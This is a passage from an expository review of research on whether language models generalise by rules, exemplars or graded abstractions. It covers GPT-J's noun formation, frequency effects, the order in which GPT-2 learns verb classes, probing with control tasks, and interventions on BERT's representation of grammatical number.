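When the model counts types, "manipulative" supports both endings equally, because it has a noun with each ending, and more distant words determine the choice. When it counts tokens, "manipulativeness" outweighs everything else. The real exemplar model behaved the same way, choosing "-ity" with types and "-ness" with tokens. The language model chose "-ness", matching the token-based result.

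### Which program matched GPT-J?

The language model was GPT-J, with six billion parameters. Its training text, the Pile, is public, so Hofmann and colleagues could train the two small programs on adjectives and nouns from the same text. They then generated 50 invented adjectives for each of the four endings and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in the Pile. They gave GPT-J each adjective in 12 different prompts, such as "Turn the given adjective into a noun", and counted the noun with the higher probability as GPT-J's choice. The scores below are the proportion of these choices that each program matched, averaged over the prompts.

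| Adjective ending | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| -ish | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| -ive | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.622 | 0.688 |
| -ous | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

All four programs always chose "-ity" for "-able", so they all have the same score, 89.3%, which is how often GPT-J chose "-ity". The same is true of "-ish" and "-ness", so the regular endings provide no evidence for either account.

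On the variable endings, the exemplar model that counts tokens did best. For "-ous" it was significantly better than the other three. For "-ive" its lead over the rule learner that counts tokens was not statistically significant, at 0.026, or about one adjective in 50.

When both programs counted types, the rule learner was closer to GPT-J on both variable endings. The results therefore favour exemplar models that count tokens, but they do not show that exemplar models generally fit better than rule learners. Even the best program did not match about 30% of GPT-J's choices. If GPT-J's answer changed with the prompt, some of these mismatches were unavoidable, because the programs gave only one answer for each adjective.

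### Frequency effects in familiar words

GPT-J might still have a rule for regular endings such as "-ish" and use analogy only for the others. Some linguists have proposed a similar mixed system for people, in which a rule produces "walked" while irregular forms depend on memory and analogy. Hofmann and colleagues tested this possibility in GPT-J using words from its training data.

Across 48,995 adjectives, GPT-J preferred the noun that was more common in the Pile 89.5% of the time, and for "-ive" adjectives it did so 84.2% of the time. The "-ive" ending doesn't reliably predict which noun is more common, so GPT-J must have retained a good deal of information about individual words.

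The researchers then looked at adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two possible nouns. They measured GPT-J's confidence as the log probability of the noun in the Pile minus that of the missing noun. If GPT-J forms regular nouns by a rule and does not store them in memory, their frequency should not affect its confidence. But for every ending and every prompt, GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occurred over 100 times than about those that occurred 10 times or fewer.

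The increase was smallest for the most regular endings. How evenly words with a given ending were divided between "-ity" and "-ness" accounted for 75% of the variation in the increase. An exemplar model predicts this pattern, because a word's own frequency adds little when all its neighbours take the same suffix.

These results are strong evidence that GPT-J stores information about even the most regular nouns, but much weaker evidence that it has no rule. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Embers of autoregression* that to understand language models we must consider the problem they are trained to solve, which is predicting the next word. That training rewards a model for giving common words high probabilities. If GPT-J had a perfect rule for "-ish" and also knew how common each noun was, it would favour "selfishness" over "selfishity" by a wider margin than it would favour a rare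 "-ness" noun over its "-ity" alternative. The frequency effect is therefore about as likely if GPT-J has both a rule and a memory for words as if it relies only on analogy.

People also seem to store regular forms. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* (Houghton, Zhou and Pluth, 2026) cites evidence that speakers shorten "don't" more in "I don't know" than in "I don't go", which would be hard to explain if they built both phrases from their parts every time. But people can also add "-s" to a made-up word like "wug", whose plural they have never heard.

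Houghton and colleagues found signs of similar storage in language models. They trained probes to recognise the preposition "up" from a model's internal states and applied them to the "up" in phrases such as "pick up". In all four text models, the more common the phrase was, the less its "up" resembled the ordinary preposition. A model can store common phrases and still generalise to new ones, so storage alone is not evidence against abstraction.

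### Do people count words differently?

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native English speakers to choose between the two nouns for each invented adjective, and scored the models against the majority choice. The exemplar model that counts types came closest, matching the majority for 76% of the adjectives in "-ive" and 64% of those in "-ous". GPT-J matched 63% and 50%, and GPT-4 matched 44% and 40%. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that people generalise from the number of different words that follow a pattern, while the language models depend too much on how often each word occurs.

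The judges disagreed so much that this comparison is fairly weak. In an earlier version of the paper, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) report that agreement beyond chance was only 0.096 for "-ive" and 0.054 for "-ous", where 1 is perfect agreement. Eleven people judged each word, so changing one or two votes could have reversed many of the majorities. On "-ous", the exemplar model that counts types beat the corresponding rule learner by 8 percentage points, or four words out of 50.

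The results for GPT-4 support the claim about tokens better than the claim about exemplars. Both programs matched GPT-4 better when they counted tokens. But the exemplar model then beat the rule learner by only one word on "-ive" (50% to 48%) and two words on "-ous" (80% to 76%), and random guessing would also score about 50%. The method also differed, because the researchers had no access to GPT-4's probabilities and had to prompt it directly to choose a noun.

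Hofmann and colleagues found another difference in how people and GPT-J treat rare words. People tend to find a rare word familiar if they recognise its parts, as in "precancellation". GPT-J gave such words slightly lower probabilities than other rare words. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-J does not break words into parts as people do. But a word can feel familiar and still be improbable. A model that understood the parts of "precancellation" perfectly should still give it a low probability, because people hardly ever write it.

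Nor do transformers always depend on tokens alone, since the models that Misra and Mahowald trained usually generalised better from more varied examples.

### Does this rule out rules, or abstraction?

Hofmann and colleagues define a rule as a pattern whose output depends only on a symbolic description of the input. By this definition, a system is not using a rule alone if a word's frequency affects its choice. But they tested only one rule learner, which applies the most reliable matching rule and ignores the rest. Another program might combine the predictions of all the matching rules, or include rules about meaning. If some of its rules were narrow enough to cover little more than the word "manipulative", it could behave much like the exemplar model. Albright and Hayes had compared rule-based and analogical programs on the past tenses that people give to invented verbs, and concluded that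 analogy alone was inadequate for that task.

The exemplar model also relies on abstractions. Before it can compare "pepulative" with "manipulative", a researcher has to describe both words by features of their sounds, match each adjective to its noun, and sort the nouns into those with "-ity" and those with "-ness". GPT-J had to learn from plain text that "manipulative" and "manipulativeness" were related. Even if GPT-J's behaviour matched the exemplar model's perfectly, this would not show that a learner can form these nouns without categories, because researchers supplied the exemplar model's categories.

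An exemplar model can also turn into something very like a rule. Nosofsky and Johansen argue that the similarity between two items is not fixed, but changes with the features a person attends to. We can include this in the distance formula by giving each feature a weight:

dᵢⱼ = Σ wₘ |xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ| (summing over every feature m)

If the model puts all the weight on the sounds of the ending, any two "-ish" adjectives are at distance 0, so it treats them exactly alike, as a rule would, whatever comes before "-ish". If it learned these weights from many examples, the weights would themselves be an abstraction. The kernel in Domingos's theorem raised the same difficulty.

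A third possibility, besides rules and exemplars, is that people learn a large network of constructions, which are pairings of form and function. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) argue for this view in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*. Some constructions are fixed words or phrases, and others have open slots. For example, "⟨time period⟩ ago" normally takes phrases such as "three years". But someone on a long drive can say "three rest stops ago", and listeners will understand the rest stops as a measure of time.

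A slot like this is an abstraction, but Weissweiler and colleagues hold that constructions are sensitive to similarity and frequency, and treat rule-like constructions as an extreme case. If GPT-J has learned a "-ness" construction of this kind, it should show frequency effects like those Hofmann and colleagues found. Their results are good evidence against a rule that ignores frequency, but not against a graded abstraction.

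### Frequency and verb agreement

*Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (Wei, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) had already reported frequency effects in a much more regular part of grammar. The researchers trained BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia so that they could control how often each verb form occurred. They tested the models on grammatical but largely meaningless sentences such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect".

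BERT chose the wrong verb form 15.6% of the time when the subject and verb had occurred together in training, and 17.6% of the time when they had not. A program that only stored the pairs from training would have been wrong half the time on new pairs. BERT therefore wasn't relying only on stored pairs, but it could still have been comparing new pairs with similar stored ones.

Wei and colleagues then removed 60 verbs from the training text and put them back at controlled frequencies. When the singular and plural forms were equally common, BERT made fewer errors as both became more frequent. When a verb form was rare, probes of BERT's internal states were also less reliable at recovering whether it was singular or plural. Failures to recover the grammatical number of the subject or verb explained most of BERT's errors. We would expect this of a system that has the general rule but has not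 yet learned which rare forms are singular and which are plural.

BERT made a different kind of error when one form of a verb was much more common than the other. In Wikipedia, "combat" is 102 times as common as "combats", partly because it is also a noun. In the controlled experiments, BERT made more errors as the competing form became more common, although the probes recovered the verb's number from its internal states as well as before. Wei and colleagues could not tell whether BERT had the rule and frequency overrode it, or it had no rule for these cases.

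Word frequency could override a grammatical rule. Suppose a singular subject favours "combats" by 20 to 1, an invented figure, while word frequency favours "combat" by 102 to 1. If the model multiplies the two ratios, it will favour "combat" by about 5 to 1. A model that has learned the category of number would then still make the error, so the error doesn't show that the category is missing.

Later work has more directly tested a regular pattern, the English use of "an" before vowel sounds and "a" before consonant sounds. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) describes invented tokens whose embeddings differed only along one direction, which carried information about sound. Three models translated sentences containing these tokens from Chinese to English, and moving a token along this direction strongly shifted the models' choice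 of article. Because the models had never seen the tokens, they could not have remembered an article for each one. An exemplar theorist could still say that the token came to resemble other words, but the resemblance would have to lie along a single dimension shared by many different words.

### Frequency and word order

The evidence on word order is mixed. English speakers say "bread and butter" far more often than "butter and bread", but they also have general preferences, such as putting short words first. In *Modeling idiosyncratic preferences*, Morgan and Levy (2015) argue that these preferences and the frequency of the particular phrase together determine the order. In *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025) tested eight language models on 594 such phrases. The models' choices depended on which order was more common, and general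 preferences had no detectable effect, even for rare phrases such as "alibis and excuses".

This is the clearest support outside word formation for the view that models rely on particular examples. But the models may have learned the general preferences and not used them for phrases they had already seen. Houghton, Sagae and Morgan acknowledge that their experiment could not distinguish these possibilities and planned to test new phrases.

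In *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 600 pairs in eight languages. The models usually preferred the more common order but were less accurate about how strong the preference was, so they do not simply copy the frequencies either.

In other cases, general patterns matter. People tend to put the shorter phrase first when they choose between "give the ball to her" and "give her the ball". *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute* (2025) found that small models gradually lost this preference as their training sentences put more long phrases first. The researchers conclude that the models learn the preference partly from sentences without verbs like "give".

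### Learning from weights and from context

GPT-J had learned its nouns in training, so any information about them was in its weights. A model can also use examples in its prompt. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared these two sources of information with a version of the colour-and-shape test, using artificial objects with two features. When small transformers learned the labels in training, they followed the rule every time they were given the new combination. When they had to learn the labels from examples in the prompt, they split their answers about equally between the two labels, as an exemplar learner would.

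This suggests that information stored in a transformer's weights can support a rule. Hofmann and colleagues had cited the large amount of training text that models store in their weights as evidence for analogy, but we cannot infer from storage alone how a model generalises. The tasks were very different, though, because a single feature predicted the label perfectly in the artificial task, while no simple feature of an "-ive" adjective determines its noun.

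Chan and colleagues also tested language models on prompts with colour and shape words. A model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule, one with 7 billion followed it less, and one with 1 billion behaved almost exactly like an exemplar learner. When they trained a small transformer on sequences that required it to follow rules from its prompt, it learned to do so. They suggest that ordinary language encourages rule-like generalisation, but that only larger models learn to generalise this way.

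Later experiments complicate the contrast. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) gave large pretrained models the same information either in the prompt or through extra training. After extra training, models could fail to reverse a relation they had learned. For example, a model trained on "Ann is Tom's mother" might be unable to answer "Who is Tom's mother?" In some cases, models generalised better when the information was in the prompt. A model may therefore store a fact in its weights but be unable to apply it more generally.

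A network can change its method during training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examined networks that learned to continue sequences produced by a set of random processes. A network could recognise which training process had produced a sequence, or it could work out the pattern from the sequence itself. The second method would also work for a new process. When the number of training processes was intermediate, the network first learned this general method and later came to rely on recognising the training processes. A test given only at the end of training would have detected the memorisation but not the general method that preceded it.

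## Does a model learn classes before it learns individual words?

A finished model that treats "give" and "sell" alike may have first learned a rough class of verbs that take a recipient, and only later how those verbs differ. Or it may have learned about each verb separately until it came to treat them similarly. Either way, the finished model could produce the same sentences. But partway through training, a model that learned the class first would treat all verbs of giving alike, while one that learned the verbs separately would treat each differently.

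Researchers can look for this difference if developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, compares this to developmental psychology, where researchers learn things from children's milestones that they could not learn from adults. Stanford CRFM (2021), a research centre, released five small GPT-2 models with different random starting weights and more than 600 checkpoints each. Jian and Manning used 450 checkpoints to study whether GPT-2 first learns about classes of verbs or individual verbs. They reported one run in detail and confirmed its behaviour in three.

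### Measuring the difference between two verbs

They took sentences from Wikipedia with verbs from four classes and cut each one off after "to the" or "with the".

| Class | Verbs | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dative | 35 | 1,841 | Chipotle gave away free burritos to the |
| Motion | 36 | 1,942 | Toby accordingly goes to the |
| Reciprocal | 16 | 465 | Cherry recalled Orr had refused to speak with the |
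| Spray–load | 16 | 404 | Ray and Devon then sprayed the table with the |

A model that has learned the classes should predict a recipient after a dative verb and a place after a verb of motion. At each checkpoint, Jian and Manning recorded the probability of every possible next token and averaged them over all the sentences with the same verb. They compared dative verbs only with motion verbs, and reciprocal verbs only with spray–load verbs, because the two classes in each pair take the same preposition.

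To measure how far apart two verbs were, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D(A, B) = ½ Σ A(x) log₂[A(x) / M(x)] + ½ Σ B(x) log₂[B(x) / M(x)] (summing over every token x)

A(x) and B(x) are the probabilities of token x after the two verbs, and M(x) is their average. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common.

Suppose only four nouns can come next: "family", "public", "airport" and "scene". The table shows invented probabilities for them, in that order and as percentages, for a model at four possible stages.

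| What the model has learned | give | sell | go | Divergence of "give" and "sell" | Divergence of "give" and "go" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Classes only | 40, 40, 10, 10 | 40, 40, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 40, 40 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Individual verbs only | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 70, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 70, 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Both | 50, 30, 10, 10 | 30, 50, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 50, 30 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

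In the second row, for example, the average of "give" and "go" is 25% for every noun, so each half of the formula uses 0.8 × log₂(1.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.4), which is 0.28.

Jian and Manning's item measure is a verb's average divergence from the other verbs in its own class. It rises when the model learns something about that verb that doesn't apply to the whole class. Their class measure is the proportion of verbs whose divergences from the other class are reliably larger than those from their own, according to a statistical test. Moving from the first row of the table to the second would raise only the class measure, and moving from the first row to the third would raise only the item measure.

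### Verb classes in GPT-2

The dative and motion classes began to separate 50 steps before verbs within a class did. For reciprocal and spray–load verbs, both kinds of separation began at the same time. The distance between classes peaked at step 3,000 for dative and motion verbs and at step 1,000 for the other pair, but verbs of the same class kept diverging until training ended at step 400,000. A model can therefore learn a class early and keep learning about individual words, which would fit the frequency effects that Hofmann and colleagues found in the fully trained GPT-J.

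Jian and Manning also tracked the probabilities of particular nouns. During training, the probability of "family" changed in much the same way after all the dative verbs, and this similarity lasted longer than it did across motion verbs. If the model had first learned about each verb separately and then grouped them, the similarity should have grown during training, but it did not grow much.

The 50-step lead is weaker evidence than it sounds. According to Stanford CRFM, the developers saved a checkpoint every 10 steps for the first 100 steps. They had to space later checkpoints much more widely to cover 400,000 steps, so the lead may be only one checkpoint. The two measures also differ in sensitivity, because the statistical test can detect a tiny but consistent difference between classes, while the item measure is an average distance that has to rise visibly. I would give more weight to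 the fact that neither pair of classes showed the opposite order, since a model that learned individual verbs first should have shown it clearly.

Another possible explanation is that a model could partly separate the classes by the type of word before the preposition, without having learned anything about "give" or "go". In "gave away free burritos to the", a noun comes just before "to", but in "goes to the" the verb does. The spray–load and reciprocal examples differ in the same way. Distinguishing these word types would still require an abstraction, but not a class of verbs. Researchers could test this explanation with passives such as "The burritos were given to the", in which the dative verb also comes just before "to".

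Jian and Manning came across a similar problem in their second experiment, which compared sentences like these:

- The person that they sold the land to
- The person thinks that they sold the land to

In the first, "the person" is already the recipient, so "to" doesn't need another noun after it, but in the second it does. GPT-2 seemed to distinguish the two types at the very start of training, but the difference came mostly from the word "thinks" and shrank when the researchers used nine different verbs in that position.

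The later, more convincing difference appeared at a median step of 950 for reciprocal verbs and 1,900 for dative verbs. GPT-2 therefore seems to have learned the pattern class by class, since one general rule for relative clauses should have affected both classes at once. But the dative sentences also contain an extra noun ("the land") and a different preposition, and either could have caused the delay.

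In all three runs, GPT-2 first learned which verbs take an object (before step 100), then the verb classes, and then relative clauses. Jian and Manning point out that this order fits theories in which children need simple abstractions before complex ones, but that it could also come from differences in how common the constructions are.

### Would a learner that stored examples look different?

To find out what learning from individual examples would look like, Jian and Manning built a much simpler program that counted the words occurring near each verb in GPT-2's training text. They gave it more and more text to imitate the course of training, and added 0.5 to each count so that no word had a probability of zero. In this program, the dative verbs first moved apart, then came back together as their counts overlapped, and only then formed two clearly distinct classes. GPT-2's verbs never came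 back together in this way.

The program's early differences between verbs may be partly noise from having seen few examples of each verb. Suppose two verbs each occur equally often with "family" and "public", but we have seen one verb only once, with "family", and the other only once, with "public". If there are four possible nouns and we add 0.5 to each count, the divergence between the verbs is 0.13. After we have seen each verb 50 times with each of these two nouns, it is 0.

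More seriously, the program never uses what it has learned about one verb to predict what follows another. It therefore tests memory without the analogy that Ambridge's exemplar theory depends on.

A fairer comparison would use something like the Generalized Context Model, which Hofmann and colleagues used for word endings. Suppose a learner has stored one noun for each of four verbs: "family" for "give", "public" for "sell", "airport" for "go" and "scene" for "walk". The distance d between two verbs is 1 if they belong to the same class and 3 if they don't. To predict what follows "give", the learner weights all four memories by how similar their verbs are to "give", calculated as e^(−c·d). A higher c makes the learner distinguish more sharply between verbs.

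| c | Divergence within a class | Divergence between classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

If c increases with experience, the learner separates the classes first and the individual verbs later, even though it has stored only exemplars. When c is 0.1, the difference between classes is about twelve times the difference within them. So a better exemplar program could probably match the general shape of GPT-2's curves.

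An exemplar theorist would still have to explain why c increases, and why "give" is closer to "sell" than to "go". As with Domingos's kernel, a measure of similarity learned from text may already contain the classes. Jian and Manning's results are therefore good evidence against a learner that starts by treating each verb in isolation, but only weak evidence against exemplar models in general.

### Broad categories before narrow ones

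Researchers who use an artificial language can decide exactly which categories there are to learn. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained very small transformers on a language in which each sentence had one word from each of four categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order. Each category had 40 words. N, P and Q each had two subcategories, and a sentence could not mix words from the first with words from the second. P and Q were divided further into groups of 10 words, and each P group could come before only one Q group. An extra word at the beginning or end of each sentence prevented the models from relying on fixed positions.

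In one model, the researchers followed the embeddings of the P and Q words through 150,000 steps. By step 24,000 the embeddings had formed two clusters, one for each broad category, with no visible structure inside them. The middle categories appeared by step 69,000 and the narrow ones by step 134,000.

Wang and colleagues then trained 100 models from different random starting points and tested them on sentences that were not in the training set. At the last position, they separately added up the probabilities of all the Q words, of those in the correct half, and of those in the correct quarter. On average, the total for all the Q words rose first, then the total for the correct half, then the total for the correct quarter. The order was the same in six versions of the language with the categories rearranged.

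The order of these totals alone proves little, because the total for the correct quarter can never be higher than the total for the half that contains it. The useful evidence is the size of the gaps between the totals. A model that has learned only that a Q word comes next should give the three groups about 100%, 50% and 25% of its probability. A model that began by memorising particular sentences would give most of its probability to words from the correct quarter, so the three totals would be nearly equal.

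An example from Wang and colleagues settles this for at least one model. At step 15,000, the model's 40 most probable words were exactly the 40 Q words, but it ranked some Q words that never occurred in that context above some from the quarter that did. The model had a broad category and was applying it too widely.

This experiment can't show that models learn classes before individual words, though, because its language has no facts about individual words. The researchers generated every combination that the grammar allowed, so all 10 words in a narrow group are used in exactly the same way. The models also had only one layer and four numbers per embedding, which left them little capacity to memorise sentences. The result is good evidence that small transformers can learn broad categories before narrow ones in a language like this one.

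### Why broad distinctions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out why a network might learn in this order. They analysed a simple network that learns the properties of things, such as that a canary can fly. The network only multiplies its input by one table of weights and the result by a second.

Their method, singular value decomposition, splits the training data into dimensions. Each dimension links a contrast between items to a contrast between properties. For example, one dimension separates animals from plants and links animals to moving. A dimension's strength, s, reflects how much of the variation in the data it accounts for.

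Suppose the network has to learn about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. The dimension that separates animals from plants has a strength of √3, or about 1.73. The one that separates the canary from the salmon has a strength of 1. If every dimension starts at a small strength ε, the time the network takes to learn one is approximately

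t = (τ / s) × ln(s / ε)

Here τ depends on the learning rate and sets the overall pace of learning. If ε is 0.01, the network takes about 3.0τ to separate animals from plants and 4.6τ to separate the canary from the salmon.

With one table of weights, the time would be τ × ln(s / ε), which gives 5.2τ and 4.6τ, so the broad distinction would have no advantage. With two tables, the size of the weights in each table affects how fast the other one changes. The weights in both tables start out tiny, so learning is slow at first and then speeds up. It speeds up sooner for a strong pattern, which gets well ahead of the weaker ones.

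This account implies that the network will make temporary mistakes. When it has learned that a salmon is an animal but not how fish differ from birds, it partly predicts that a salmon can fly. A network with one table never makes this kind of mistake. Saxe and colleagues compare the mistake to young children's belief that worms have bones, which nobody has taught them.

A transformer is far more complicated than this network. Jones and McClelland, in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, tested whether the theory also describes a transformer with a single layer. They trained it on 92 sentences such as "robin can fly". The transformer first learned which words usually follow "can" or "has", whatever the subject. It then separated plants from animals, trees from flowers and finally one tree from another, with the stronger dimensions emerging first.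 For a while it increasingly predicted that a pine has leaves, although the pine was the only plant in the data without them. It later corrected this mistake.

The task was easier than real language in one important way, because the subject always came immediately before "can" or "has". The model therefore hardly had to learn which words to attend to. Jones and McClelland note that it would have to learn this for a sentence such as "The robin in the tree has wings".

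Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, looked for grammatical categories in a table that records which words can follow which contexts in a text. In a simplified collection of children's stories, no single dimension of the table matched a grammatical category, but combinations of five or more dimensions picked out groups such as past-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names. Broad groups such as verbs needed fewer dimensions than narrow ones such as past-tense verbs.

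Zhao and Thrampoulidis also trained a two-layer transformer, which distinguished animals from plants before it learned finer groups. But their proof that stronger dimensions are learned first uses a simpler measure of error than language models normally use. They leave open how well transformers fit the theory.

### Does this explain abstraction or explain it away?

Halfway through training, Saxe and colleagues' network already has an abstraction, since it treats the canary and the salmon much alike and the oak differently. The network may form this category merely by picking up the largest patterns in its data, but that is no reason to deny that it has formed one.

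The theory does weaken Jian and Manning's suggestion that language models have a bias towards forming abstractions. If Saxe and colleagues are right, the bias is towards whatever accounts for the most variation, which need not be a class. Suppose the data about the four living things included ten facts true only of the canary, instead of one. About 90% of the weight of the strongest dimension would then fall on the canary, and the network would learn about it before separating animals from plants. Saxe and colleagues also describe data in which narrow categories have an advantage over broad ones, because items in different narrow categories are unusually dissimilar.

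Research on ordinary language models suggests that they learn some individual words early. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) found that models' predictions first approach the overall frequencies of words, whatever the context. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) found that models learn frequent tokens earlier, and it describes the early stage of training as learning short word sequences. According to Trott, the models in that study were most like a table of single-word frequencies at about step 1,000, and later came to resemble tables of two-word sequences, then three, four and five.

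A model at the two-word stage predicts the next word from the last word alone. It has learned a good deal about what follows the very common word "the", but it makes the same prediction after "gave the burritos to the" as after "went to the", so it has not yet learned verb classes. Models may therefore learn classes before individual words for the verbs that Jian and Manning studied, without doing so for everything they learn.

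Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by adding one very common word with its own unusual pattern to a language like the one Wang and colleagues used. If the model learns the largest patterns first, it should learn that word's pattern before the word's class, whereas if it is biased towards classes themselves, it should still learn the class first.

The order of learning is also weak evidence of whether a model generalises by rule or by similarity. In Saxe and colleagues' theory, a network that learns "a blick can move" will also attribute to the blick other properties that the network represents similarly to moving. This is generalisation by similarity, as in an exemplar model.

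Jian and Manning's main result comes from one small model trained on English. It refutes the claim that a transformer has to learn verbs one at a time, but it does not show that larger models or models of other languages learn in the same order. Model size does affect some aspects of training. Trott studied when Pythia models came to prefer "I gave him the ball" or "I gave the ball to him". Preferences began to match across models with different random starting weights after about 0.5 to 1 billion tokens, and earlier in larger models. Agreement then fell for a time and recovered mainly in the larger models.

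Even in GPT-2 small, a class that appears by step 300 may not have the same role at step 400,000. The model could still rely on it for every dative verb, or it could have learned enough about "give" and "sell" individually to rely on the class only for rare verbs such as "bequeath". The curves could look the same in both cases because they track only the model's predictions.

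## What does evidence from inside the model add?

A model's outputs can show that it treats "give" and "sell" alike, but not whether it represents anything the two verbs have in common. To find out, researchers have to examine the numbers the model computes from a sentence before predicting the next word. They can train a classifier, called a probe, on these numbers to test whether the model encodes a category, or alter the numbers to test whether the model uses one.

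### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model encodes parts of speech. The researcher runs several thousand labelled sentences through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and records the list of numbers for each word at one layer. A training program then teaches a small classifier to predict each word's label from its list alone, and the researcher tests the classifier on new sentences. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each label a score:

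score = w · h + c

Here h is the word's list of numbers, w is a list of weights the probe has learned for that label, and c is a constant. The probe chooses the label with the highest score. It can separate two categories perfectly only if a flat boundary divides them. Some researchers use a small neural network as the probe instead, because it can draw curved boundaries.

A successful probe can show that the model encodes a category, but not that the model uses it, because later layers may ignore the information that the probe reads. The probe may also have learned the categories itself. If the list of numbers identifies each word, a large enough probe can memorise which words in the vocabulary are nouns, such as "dog" and "table". The model would then have supplied only the identity of each word.

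Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 parts of speech and used that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then compared the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

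They tried several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a network slightly older than BERT.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network was hardly better than the linear probe at identifying parts of speech, but it could memorise almost any labelling. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because probes can identify individual words more easily there.

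Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, describes them as a baseline for probes. But a high score on random labels isn't always due to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different type of probe, which scored 74% on random labels. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a model's numbers can't help with random labels. If each word can be identified very clearly from those numbers, any word-by-word labelling becomes easier to learn. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to distrust a probe's success, but not evidence that the model lacks the category.

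### Reversing a subject's grammatical number

To test whether a model uses a category, a researcher has to intervene. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, did this with BERT and sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy". BERT usually prefers "is" to "are" here, although the nearest noun is plural. The experiment had four steps:

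1. They ran sentences with singular and plural subjects through BERT and recorded the 768 numbers at the subject's position in one layer.
2. They trained a linear probe to distinguish singular from plural subjects. The probe's weights define a direction along which the two kinds of subject differ.
3. They removed the information along this direction and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until they had up to eight directions.
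4. In new sentences, they moved BERT's numbers to the opposite side along these directions, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are".

The change in the fourth step is

h′ = h − α Σ λⱼ bⱼ (summing over the directions found)

Here bⱼ is one of the directions, λⱼ is how far the original list h extends along it, and α is the strength of the intervention. Suppose h has only two numbers, (2, 1), and there is one direction, (0.6, 0.8). Then λ is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If α is 1, the new list is (0.8, −0.6), which extends 0 along the direction, so the information about grammatical number is gone. If α is 2, the new list is (−0.4, −2.2), which extends −2, so a subject that looked singular now looks just as strongly plural. The part of h at right angles to the direction does not change.

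When Hao and Linzen changed the information about number for every word at layer 8, BERT went from getting 91.7% of the verbs right to getting 84.6% wrong. If the intervention had merely erased the subject's number, BERT would have had to guess and would have got about half the verbs right. The result is closer to what reversing the number would produce, which is nearly all the verbs wrong. BERT was therefore evidently using this information to choose the verb.

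Two checks support this conclusion. Applying the same intervention to words other than nouns and verbs did not make BERT worse at predicting those words. Moving them along eight random directions instead increased BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, by a factor of about 53. The results were also similar in 25 other BERT models trained from different starting weights.

So BERT uses a category of grammatical number that covers many subjects. The category is not explicit, because each direction is a combination of all 768 numbers. The evidence is limited to one type of sentence and to the choice between "is" and "are". The largest effects came with α set to 5, which puts the list four times as far on the plural side as it was on the singular side. BERT may never compute such extreme values from a real sentence.

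### One category for several constructions

Linguists also use categories to explain what different sentences have in common. In "I wonder what the lion ate" and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate", nothing follows "ate" because its object comes earlier. Linguists call the earlier phrase a filler and the empty place a gap. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) asked whether language models process such sentences in the same way.

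They studied seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and sentences like the one about the gazelle. For each, they wrote pairs such as "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man liked". A full stop can follow the first, but the second needs an object such as "him". They then replaced part of the model's state for one sentence with the corresponding part of its state for the other:

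b + (s · a − b · a) a

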